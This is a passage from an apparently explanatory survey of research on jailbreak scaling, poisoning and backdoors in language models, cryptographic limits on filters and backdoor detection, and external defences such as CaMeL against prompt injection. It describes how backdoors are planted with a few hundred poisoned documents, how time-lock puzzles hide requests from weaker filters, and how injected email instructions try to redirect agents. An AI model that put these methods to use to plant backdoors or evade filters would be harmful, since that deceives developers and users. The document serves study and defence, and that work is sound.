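To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can give the same information in many different words. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key term. In that experiment, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

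The method can also help a team decide how to spend a testing budget. Jones and colleagues used it to predict whether a cheap model that writes many test messages would find a worse one than an expensive model that writes few. Their forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

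All of this assumes that the test messages resemble the ones users will send. The experiments covered increases of at most a thousandfold, but a popular chatbot would need a forecast over a much larger range.

### Capability and context

Other researchers have forecast jailbreak success from the capability gap, meaning how much more capable the attacker is than the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 500 pairs of language models in which one model tried to jailbreak the other by imitating human testers. The success rate rose along an S-shaped curve as this gap grew, from low when the target was far more capable to high when the attacker was.

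The researchers also checked the curve against frontier models left out of the fit. Some early Llama models did not follow the curve, and stronger attack methods shifted all of it, so the gap alone doesn't determine the success rate.

The curve implies that human testers, whose abilities stay roughly constant, will become less effective as models overtake them. People still outperformed automated search in the 2025 competition run by Nasr and colleagues, but this is only indirect evidence because the competition tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The curve also implies that a model already in use becomes easier to jailbreak as attackers obtain better models, even if the target doesn't change, so old test results may understate the current risk.

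An S-shaped curve also appears in Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, which concerns models that handle both text and images. Such models imitate examples in their input, and the theory treats each example as evidence about whether to behave in a "safe" or a "harmful" mode. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the harmful mode divided by the probability of the safe one. If λ is the initial probability of the harmful mode and each harmful example adds the same amount of evidence α (unrelated to Biroli's α), then after k examples

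log-odds = ln(λ / (1 − λ)) + kα.

Suppose λ is 0.1% and α is 0.5. The log-odds of the harmful mode start at −6.9. After ten examples its probability is about 13%, and after 20 it is about 96%. In a test that stopped at five examples, the probability would be only about 1%. Harmless examples lower the log-odds, and examples that resemble one another raise them less than varied ones do.

Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on several models agreed with these predictions. But most of the predictions are only about whether success rises or falls when something changes, and a rival theory could easily predict the same. To check whether there are two modes, they examined the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and found that two clusters described it better than one, three or four. They recorded this activity with different sets of examples in the input, so the clusters may partly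 reflect differences between the inputs.

The theory also suggests a defence: adding harmless examples to the input as counter-evidence. Adding eight to every input lowered the average score of a larger Qwen model on ordinary tasks from 79.1 to 76.8. The defence therefore adds them only when a separate detector is unsure whether a request is harmful.

### Attackers who learn

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that a request's chance of success stays the same however many attempts have failed. Kazdan and colleagues state that this excludes adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker uses each reply to improve the next attempt. Biroli also excludes attacks that iteratively refine their inputs, and Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt. The assumption also leaves out defenders who respond. A company that closes an account after several suspicious requests will stop many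 attackers long before their thousandth attempt.

Feng and colleagues forecast that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini would have a success rate of 74.3% after 1,000 attempts, and the actual rate was 75.2%. A different attack reached almost 100% after the same number of attempts, with the same model, requests and judge. A developer who had tested only the weaker attack would have underestimated the danger, even with an accurate forecast for that attack.

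*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) takes a step towards covering attackers who learn. It treats an attack as a search with limited computation, and measures success against the number of arithmetic operations used. A developer can therefore compare attacks that refine their inputs with attacks that simply retry, given the same amount of computation. The curve relating success to computation still has to be measured separately for each method, including any new one an attacker invents.

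## What predicts whether data poisoning works

Defenders want to know how much poisoned data an attacker must plant in a model's training set for an attack to work. Researchers measure this as a share of the training data or as a number of examples, and the difference matters because training sets keep growing. If an attack needs 0.1% of the data, the attacker must plant ten times as many examples when the training set is ten times larger, but adding clean data doesn't protect against an attack that needs a fixed 250 documents.

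### Spoiling a model's overall accuracy

In a theorem first presented in 1988, the share decides. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, imagined an adversary who controls a share of the training examples, can replace them with anything, and has unlimited computing power. They proved that, for almost any kind of rule a program might try to learn, it cannot guarantee an error rate below e if the adversary's share is

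e / (1 + e)

or more. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

Suppose a program is learning to filter spam in one of two possible worlds. In the first, messages about loans are spam and messages about holidays are legitimate. In the second, it is the other way round. In both worlds, these messages make up 10% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate mail, and the rest of the mail is easy to classify.

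In the first world, 90 of every 100 genuine spam messages are obvious spam and 10 are about loans. The adversary adds 10 holiday messages labelled as spam. In the second world, the 10 genuine messages are about holidays, and the adversary adds 10 about loans. In both worlds, the program is trained on the same mixture of 90 obvious spam messages, 10 about loans and 10 about holidays. The adversary does the same with the legitimate mail. However the program classifies loan and holiday messages, in at least one world it will misclassify 10% of the spam or 10% of the legitimate mail, although the adversary supplied only 10 of every 110 messages.

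Collecting more messages doesn't help, because the two worlds still look the same. Random mistakes do much less damage. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many programs can learn to any desired accuracy even when random errors make nearly half of the labels wrong.

Kearns and Li also proved that, for many kinds of rule, a program can achieve an error rate of e if the adversary controls less than e/4 of the examples. The program does this by finding the rule that fits as many of the examples as possible, which may take impractically long. If the target error rate is 10%, an adversary with 9.1% of the data can therefore always stop the program from reaching it. If the adversary has less than 2.5%, a program with enough time and data can always reach the target for these kinds of rule.

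The share also appears to govern the general quality of language models. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the training data and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

C × sᵃ,

where s is the corrupted share and C and a are constants. They proved that if a model's training objective changes smoothly with s, a should normally be 2, so doubling the share would quadruple the damage. In their experiments a was not a whole number, and both constants changed with the size of the model and the length of training. A forecaster therefore can't apply a curve measured on a small model directly to a large one.

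### Planting a backdoor

Backdoors behave differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They increased the amount of training text with model size, using about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

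The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that researchers can measure before a model has learned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

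Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training text, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

"Near-constant" is still a loose description, because the team tried only three quantities of poisoned documents. The true threshold could have more than doubled between the smallest and largest models without the results showing it. However, models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, which is finer evidence that the threshold didn't rise much.

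Souly and colleagues then continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data meant to implant a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples it processes before each update. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a backdoor. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

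They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers turn a model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. They fitted a formula to the results and estimated that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They caution that other formulas might fit equally well.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, they needed 20 poisoned examples for 80% success. That rose to 90 when they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a sixteenth. In these experiments, the learning rate affected the number of examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did.

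### Why the two results are compatible

Kearns and Li's theorem concerns errors on ordinary inputs. Their adversary has to match the genuine messages about loans or holidays one for one, so more genuine mail requires more poisoned messages. If a trigger phrase never appears in clean data, the attacker has no genuine examples to match, and training on another billion clean documents teaches the model nothing about what should follow the phrase. A backdoor also adds almost nothing to the overall error rate, because ordinary users never type the trigger.

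There is a hint of this in the theorem. If the disputed messages were one in a million instead of one in ten, the adversary would need only about one example in a million. But the theorem doesn't give the minimum number of examples needed to teach a neural network a new behaviour, which is what Souly and colleagues measured.

If a training set were 100 times larger than the largest in the experiments, an attacker who wanted to make the model less accurate in general would need 100 times as much poisoned data. An attacker who wanted the model to produce gibberish after a trigger would still need about 250 documents, if the pattern holds at that scale. Neither result can be used to estimate how much poisoned data a more complicated backdoor would need.

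The number of documents a poisoning attack needs can at least be converted into the number of attempts an attacker must make. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that text planted on a public web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set. Getting 250 documents in would therefore take roughly 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automation.

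### A harder goal

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning could produce a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs a malicious command whenever a trigger appears. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the agent ran the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

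With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five models the team trained. The table shows results with more poisoned documents, all for the same rare trigger. Where the team trained three models, the table gives the average and the range.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
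| 1.7 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data predicts these results well. The more successful of the two attacks on models with 1.7 billion parameters used a tenth as many poisoned documents as the other, and a smaller share. Some of this is chance, since the first, third and fourth rows each describe a single model, and models trained on the same mixture varied widely.

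Model size and the way the poisoned documents were written made a larger difference, so a forecast based only on how much poison an attacker can plant would miss their effects. With a trigger that can occur naturally in users' requests, and 0.1% of the text poisoned, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Writing the poisoned documents differently cut the rate at 4 billion parameters to 3.2%.

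These results don't refute the finding about gibberish, which Souly and colleagues measured without any later training. When they trained their poisoned Pythia model to answer in English, its backdoor almost disappeared. For Hu and colleagues, 250 documents may have been too few because the attack's goal was harder or because clean training followed the poisoning. Their experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

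Planting a backdoor through fine-tuning may also take more poisoned examples for an agent than for a chatbot. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but in 161 runs no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model had written the lists while instructed to answer in German, and every request for a list included the name Michael. The lists themselves contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests contained other names or no name, the model answered in German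 to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. With the total held at 30,000 lists, success peaked when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues think clean examples provide a contrast. If every list comes with the name Michael, the model can link the influence of German to writing lists, and so not show it in conversation. With clean lists in the data, the task alone no longer predicts that influence, so the model links it to the name. This explanation implies that the clean data must resemble the poisoned data, and unrelated data did weaken the effect. They saw a similar pattern in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where adding 9,000 clean images raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

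A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The experiments also show that the constant-number rule has limits, since the same 5,000 examples had no effect in one training set and a large effect in another.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why so little poisoned data is enough. Seddik and Seddik analysed how strong a trigger must be to backdoor a very simple classifier when the attacker controls a share π of one class. The required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2) if the classifier's internal features are fixed, and to π^(−1/4) if they can adapt to the data. Cutting the share to a hundredth therefore requires a trigger ten times stronger with fixed features, but only about three times stronger with adaptive ones.

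They present this as the theoretical counterpart of Souly and colleagues' result, but in their formula the share of poisoned data still matters. That share fell about 22-fold between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest language models, so the trigger should have needed to be about 2.2 times stronger, yet the same kind of trigger worked on both. Their main tests also used shares of 1% to 36%, thousands of times higher than in the language models. The theory helps explain why learning features makes backdoors easier to plant, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant.

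### A defence that takes a vote

Developers can't rely on finding a backdoor after training, because cryptographers have proved that some are undetectable. A certified defence instead limits what poisoned data can do. Levine and Feizi proposed one in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020):

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups, based only on the example itself.
2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each group.
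3. The classifiers vote, and the most common answer wins.

A poisoned example that an attacker adds ends up in one group, so it can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. If the winner leads by more than 2m votes, no set of m added examples can change the answer. Suppose 620 of 1,000 classifiers answer "cat" and 300 answer "dog". The lead is 320, so the answer is safe against any 159 added examples. (Altering an existing example can change two votes, because the new version may go to a different group.)

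The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker chooses the examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool the classifiers if the training data were not poisoned.

The drawback is that each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. With 50,000 training images and 1,000 groups, each would be trained on about 50 images. Fewer groups would make the individual classifiers more accurate but reduce the largest possible lead.

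Protecting language models this way would require making them far smaller. To protect an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models that all agree. If a developer divided the text used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model among 501 models, each would get about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The developer would also have to run all 501 models to produce each word.

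A later version, Finite Aggregation, improves the guarantee by using each example in several classifiers, but there may be little room to improve it further. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, the number of poisoned examples it can tolerate in a training set of N is roughly proportional to N/n. Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if the developer uses the most data-efficient learning method.

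If the conjecture is right, a developer who uses voting can protect a model by adding clean data, since ten times as much data would let the model tolerate about ten times as many poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' models, which were trained in the ordinary way, got almost no such benefit from extra data. But voting requires each voter to learn the task from its own portion of the data, and language models need so much text that few developers would have enough to divide it hundreds of ways.

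## Security definitions and impossibility proofs for language models

Voting among classifiers protects only against poisoned data. Cryptographers use security games and reductions to cover everything an attacker of a stated strength might do. Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI systems, but most of their theorems show what defenders can't do.

### A game for AI systems

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes any AI system, from an image classifier to an agent, with two main algorithms. LEARN turns training data into a model in one or more rounds. INFER takes the model, a prompt and a context (such as system instructions or retrieved documents) and produces a result.

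A predicate φ marks each combination of prompt, context and result as acceptable or unacceptable. An acceptable result must be correct, useful and harmless, so a model that refuses every request fails. A system is p-complete if its results are acceptable with probability at least p when nobody tampers with it or studies the model for weaknesses.

The attacker wins by getting an unacceptable result. The attacker always writes the prompt, and four flags state what else they can do:

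- *see_model*: inspect the model, including its weights.
- *black_box*: try out prompts on the finished model first.
- *inject_learn*: change the training data, as in data poisoning.
- *inject_infer*: choose the context, as in prompt injection.

A second predicate cancels trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. The attacker's advantage is

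Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p).

If a chatbot gives unacceptable results 2% of the time without an attacker and 30% of the time with one, the advantage is 0.28.

With this baseline, an attacker's advantage can be small even when the model is easy to break. The probability p has to hold for prompts from any efficient procedure that hasn't seen the model, including copying a known jailbreak from the internet. If that jailbreak works 60% of the time, p is at most 0.4, so even an attacker who always wins has an advantage of at most 0.4. The advantage therefore means little unless developers also report p.

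Villa and colleagues also prove that designers can combine two secure parts, one that proposes results and one that checks them against a separate criterion. Under attack, the combined system's failure rate is at most the sum of the two parts' rates, so if one part fails 5% of the time and the other 3%, the limit is 8%. People who add layers of safeguards often hope to multiply the rates, but that works only if each layer can catch the other's mistakes.

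### Usefulness against confidentiality

In the framework's game for confidential training data, the attacker supplies n − 1 training examples and two candidates for the last one. A referee adds one candidate at random, trains the model and gives it to the attacker. If the attacker can identify the added example with probability ½ + ε, the attacker's advantage is ε.

Villa and colleagues prove that a very small ε makes a model useless. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using n labelled photographs.

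1. Swap the label on one photograph and retrain. The chance that the model gives a new photograph its original label can change by at most 2ε, or the attacker could use that photograph to detect the swap.
2. Swap the other labels one at a time. After n swaps, the chance has changed by at most 2nε.
3. Every cat in the training data now has the label "dog", and every dog the label "cat". If the learning algorithm attaches no meaning to these names, it learns the reversed task equally well. The chance of giving the original label has therefore fallen from p to 1 − p.
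4. This is a change of 2p − 1, so p can be at most ½ + nε.

Goldwasser and Micali's reduction changed a message one bit at a time in the same way. Cryptographers usually require ε to be so small that nε is also close to zero, which would leave the classifier barely better than chance.

The conflict is much milder with ordinary numbers. For 10,000 photographs and an accuracy of 99%, the formula requires ε to be at least 0.000049. This allows a classifier to be accurate while an attacker is right only 50.005% of the time, which few owners of training data would object to. The theorem rules out giving every example confidentiality of cryptographic strength, but it doesn't rule out weaker protection. The assumption about names may also fail for a language model that has learned what a cat is from other text.

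Villa and colleagues suggest protecting only the data that needs it. They note that someone must first identify that data, which is another classification problem.

### A predicate nobody can compute

The framework's main limit is φ, since no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for such general systems, as Villa and colleagues acknowledge. If a user asks an assistant about their next meeting, the answer "it is the one which follows your current meeting" is correct but useless. Users, developers and regulators may also disagree about what is acceptable.

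In an encryption game, the referee only compares the attacker's guess with a coin toss, so anyone can run the game and get the same verdict. To get a number from the AI game, researchers have to replace φ with a person or program that judges the results, so the number depends on the judge, as it did in Feng and colleagues' jailbreak tests.

The framework helps developers state which attackers a security claim covers, but it does not bound an attacker's advantage against any existing language model. It could be more useful for narrow policies that a program can check, such as a ban on sending money.

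### Backdoors that tests can't find

Impossibility theorems are easier to prove than security guarantees because one bad case is enough. They show that an attack or untrustworthy model exists, but not how likely anyone is to encounter it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

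Their first theorem covers a bank that can only query the model. If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then any classifier can carry an undetectable backdoor. The proof uses a backdoor that responds only to inputs containing a valid digital signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so a tester has almost no chance of finding an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

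The second theorem holds even if the bank can inspect every weight and all the training data, but it applies only to certain networks with one hidden layer. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The bank would have to solve a lattice problem, the kind much post-quantum cryptography relies on, to detect the tampering.

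These theorems also limit tests of robustness. A reliable test must reject a backdoored network, because every input to the network has an adversarial example. If the test can't distinguish that network from an honestly trained one, it will reject the honestly trained one almost as often. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier instead of testing it. But it protects only against input changes up to a chosen size, and a trainer who knows that size can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

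The first theorem predicts that a company that buys a model can't rule out a backdoor by querying it, no matter how many queries it makes. It doesn't predict whether the seller has planted one. The second theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models. Later researchers extended it to some language models, but only by assuming that even those without backdoors contain deliberately obfuscated programs.

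An undetectable backdoor may also give its owner little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key to the 2022 lattice construction can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Their own backdoor, for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix, gives its owner a provable advantage in finding different inputs with nearly identical outputs.

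Even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely detect this backdoor if the first layer compresses its input enough. If the layer turns n numbers into m, the tester's advantage is at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. This bound is about 0.01 when n is 10,000 times m and 0.1 when n is 100 times m.

All these backdoors require control of the training process or the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an outsider who can only poison the data is weaker. Suppose information about a secret trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model learns the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either.

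Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 triggers. For a simple secret rule, the attacker's models separated triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. For a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed close to 50%.

The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, and finding them may be the hardest part. When Kaneko used an automated search to find such examples, the defender could reconstruct triggers made of up to eight strings but usually failed with ten. So poisoned backdoors can still be hard to find, but the proofs of undetectability don't apply to them.

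### Filters weaker than the model

Before passing prompts to a large model, many companies check them with a small filter that uses little compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter can't protect every possible model.

The main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. A harmful request hides inside such a puzzle, in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't, and without solving it the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues prove related theorems for stronger filters and for filters that check outputs:

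| What the filter checks | Filters covered | Hardness assumption | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | None |
| Prompts | Any efficient filter | One-way functions | The model shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Prompts | Any efficient filter | Public-key encryption | The model has a secret key, and the attacker uses the matching public key |
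| Outputs | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles | The proof chooses the standard of harm to suit the model |

Each theorem shows that some model defeats the filters. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had looked like a theoretical edge case. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan cite more direct evidence, a 2025 attack by Fairoze and colleagues that got past the prompt filters of chatbots from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral.

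The theorem about outputs is less convincing. Villa and colleagues object that the model and the judge of harm communicate through a hidden channel that the filter can't read. An output counts as harmful because of a secret message, even if the visible text is innocent. Most harmful outputs are harmful because of what people can read in them, although the hidden channel could describe a malicious model that sends instructions to an accomplice.

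A company can conclude from the theorems that no filter that uses much less computation than its model will come with a guarantee for all models, but it can't calculate how many attacks its own filter will miss. The theorems don't cover defences that examine the model's internal activity, and the main theorem doesn't cover filters that use as much computation as the model.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) prove that every classification task that can be learned with little enough computation has either an attack that beats all much weaker defenders or a defence that beats all much weaker attackers. "Much weaker" means having less than roughly the square root of the other side's computing power. Ignoring constants, the side with this advantage could use a trillion operations to beat any opponent limited to far fewer than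 a million. The theorem doesn't establish which side has the advantage in a given task, or what happens when both sides have similar computing power.

For tasks with many valid answers, such as text generation, Gluch and colleagues constructed an example in which neither such an attack nor such a defence exists when the gap is slightly smaller. A defender can still succeed by doing more computation after seeing the input. This supports experiments in which models resisted attacks better when given more time to reason. But the task is artificial, and the proof gives no estimate of how much reasoning a chatbot would need.

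### The length of a successful prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a limit that gives a number. They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. The bad part has weight α, which safety training makes small but not zero. Each sentence typical of the bad part gives, on average, at least β units of evidence that the text comes from that part. A prompt of

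(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is then enough to make the model behave almost as badly as its bad part, where ε measures the remaining difference.

The proof relies on a language model adapting to the text it has read. Each bad sentence in the prompt typically multiplies the odds of the bad part by at least e^β, so enough bad sentences will overcome any α above zero, however small. Zhang and colleagues' theory of harmful examples uses similar arithmetic.

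Experiments on Meta's Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. If ε is 0.1, the formula implies that an attacker needs one to seven sentences. Some common defences add little, such as generating 1,000 answers and always showing the best-behaved one, which adds at most about one and a half sentences. Instructions that tell the model to behave well help more, because the length the attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the model's polite refusals also count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more in total.

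Wolf and colleagues estimated that a prompt of about three sentences would be enough to elicit one bad behaviour from Llama 2 13B, and the model did begin to behave badly at around that length. They estimated the length from the same model's response to the same kind of prompt, so the agreement is a consistency check rather than a forecast. They also could not extract the model's bad part, so in its place they used a copy they had trained to behave badly.

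The theorem assumes that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt contains, and that every further sentence adds evidence. It doesn't apply if training removes a behaviour completely. The experiments tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, rather than dangerous instructions.

Still, this result comes closest to a usable forecast. A developer could estimate α and β for a new model, calculate a prompt length and test whether prompts of that length work. If the prompts failed, either the assumptions or the stand-in for the bad part would be wrong. The formula doesn't include the effect of filters outside the model or the effort needed to find suitable sentences, which could be large for an attacker without a good stand-in.

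Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller in a model without safety training. They conjecture from this that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger with each sentence.

### The search for a hardness assumption

The theorems about backdoors and filters rely on problems whose difficulty protects the attacker. A fast method for solving lattice problems, for example, would expose the 2022 backdoor. Defenders of language models have not agreed on a problem whose difficulty would protect them in the way that the difficulty of factoring protects users of RSA. They would need a precise claim that anyone could try to refute, such as that nobody with a stated amount of computing power can make a particular model break a particular rule.

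Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan say that researchers who face an impossibility result can weaken the definition of security, assume a weaker attacker or adopt a new class of assumptions. They call for new computationally hard problems because cryptography mostly uses exact arithmetic in finite number systems, while machine learning uses real numbers.

Some researchers have borrowed the assumption that noisy parities are hard to learn. In this problem, someone secretly chooses a few positions in a string of bits. For each of many random strings, they report whether the bits at those positions add up to an odd or even number, but some reports are wrong. The task is to work out the positions from the strings and reports. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) uses a version of this assumption to hide a watermark, a statistical mark that identifies a model's text. *Sequences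 of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) uses another version to prove that no efficient program can learn every model in a simple class from samples of its output, but neither result makes a model harder to jailbreak.

Bogdanov and colleagues point to a hard problem in random projection, which machine learning already uses to compress a long list of numbers into a short one while roughly preserving the distances between lists. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody can efficiently find two different lists of whole numbers, within a fixed range, that end up extremely close together after projection. This is surprising because such hardness usually requires careful design. However, the result requires the projection to stay random and fixed, and developers train the layers of a language model.

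Defenders' closest candidate for a cryptographic assumption concerns image classifiers. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) trained many classifiers that each divide the classes into two random groups. One classifier might separate cats and ships from everything else. The groupings are secret, and the combined system gives the label that best fits all the answers, or abstains if none fits well. Shi and colleagues assumed that no small change to an image can fool nearly all classifiers of this kind, and proved that a successful attack on the combined system would violate this assumption.

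In their tests on handwritten digits, for any pair of digits, standard attacks fooled these classifiers at most 14% of the time on average. But the attacks were not adaptive, and the proof covers only attackers who choose all their queries in advance. The assumption also concerns what happens as the number of classes grows, while the test data had only ten. There is no obvious way to extend it to a chatbot, which doesn't sort its inputs into a fixed set of classes.

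A useful assumption would also need an adjustable parameter, like the length of an RSA key, that makes attacks much harder with little extra work for the defender. Under Wolf and colleagues' formula, making a model's badly behaved component a billion times less likely adds only one to four sentences to the prompt an attacker needs.

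## Protecting AI agents with rules enforced outside the model

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will resist prompt injection, so some developers assume that it will be fooled and rely on ordinary software to limit the damage. Such limits matter most for agents, language models that can use tools such as programs that send email or transfer money. Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do because of a mistake or an injected instruction.

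Web developers once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form and the database runs them because the website has mixed the visitor's text with its own commands. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that developers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before adding the visitor's text, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so a language model can't do this internally and the separation has to happen outside the model.

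### An email task under CaMeL

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this called CaMeL, which uses two language models. The planner reads only the user's request and decides which tools to use. Untrusted text goes to the second model, the reader, which can't use any tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system using the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

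1. The planner turns the request into a short program: fetch the latest email, find Bob's address in it, and send a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as untrusted.
3. The reader looks for Bob's address in the email. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planner, and labels it as untrusted too because it came from untrusted text.
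4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. Here, the agent may always fetch email, but may send it without asking only if the recipient is someone the user already trusts. Otherwise, the user has to approve the message.

Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. These instructions may fool the reader, but the reader can only return an address, and the program has no step that forwards the inbox. The attacker can still make the reader return the wrong address. If that address belongs to a stranger, the policy stops the reminder until the user approves it, but if it belongs to another trusted contact, the reminder goes to the wrong person.

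In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models, but without the labels. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that the split alone was not enough. An attacker who could tamper with the user's meeting notes could change an address in them and receive a confidential document, even though the planner had chosen the right steps.

### What the design predicts

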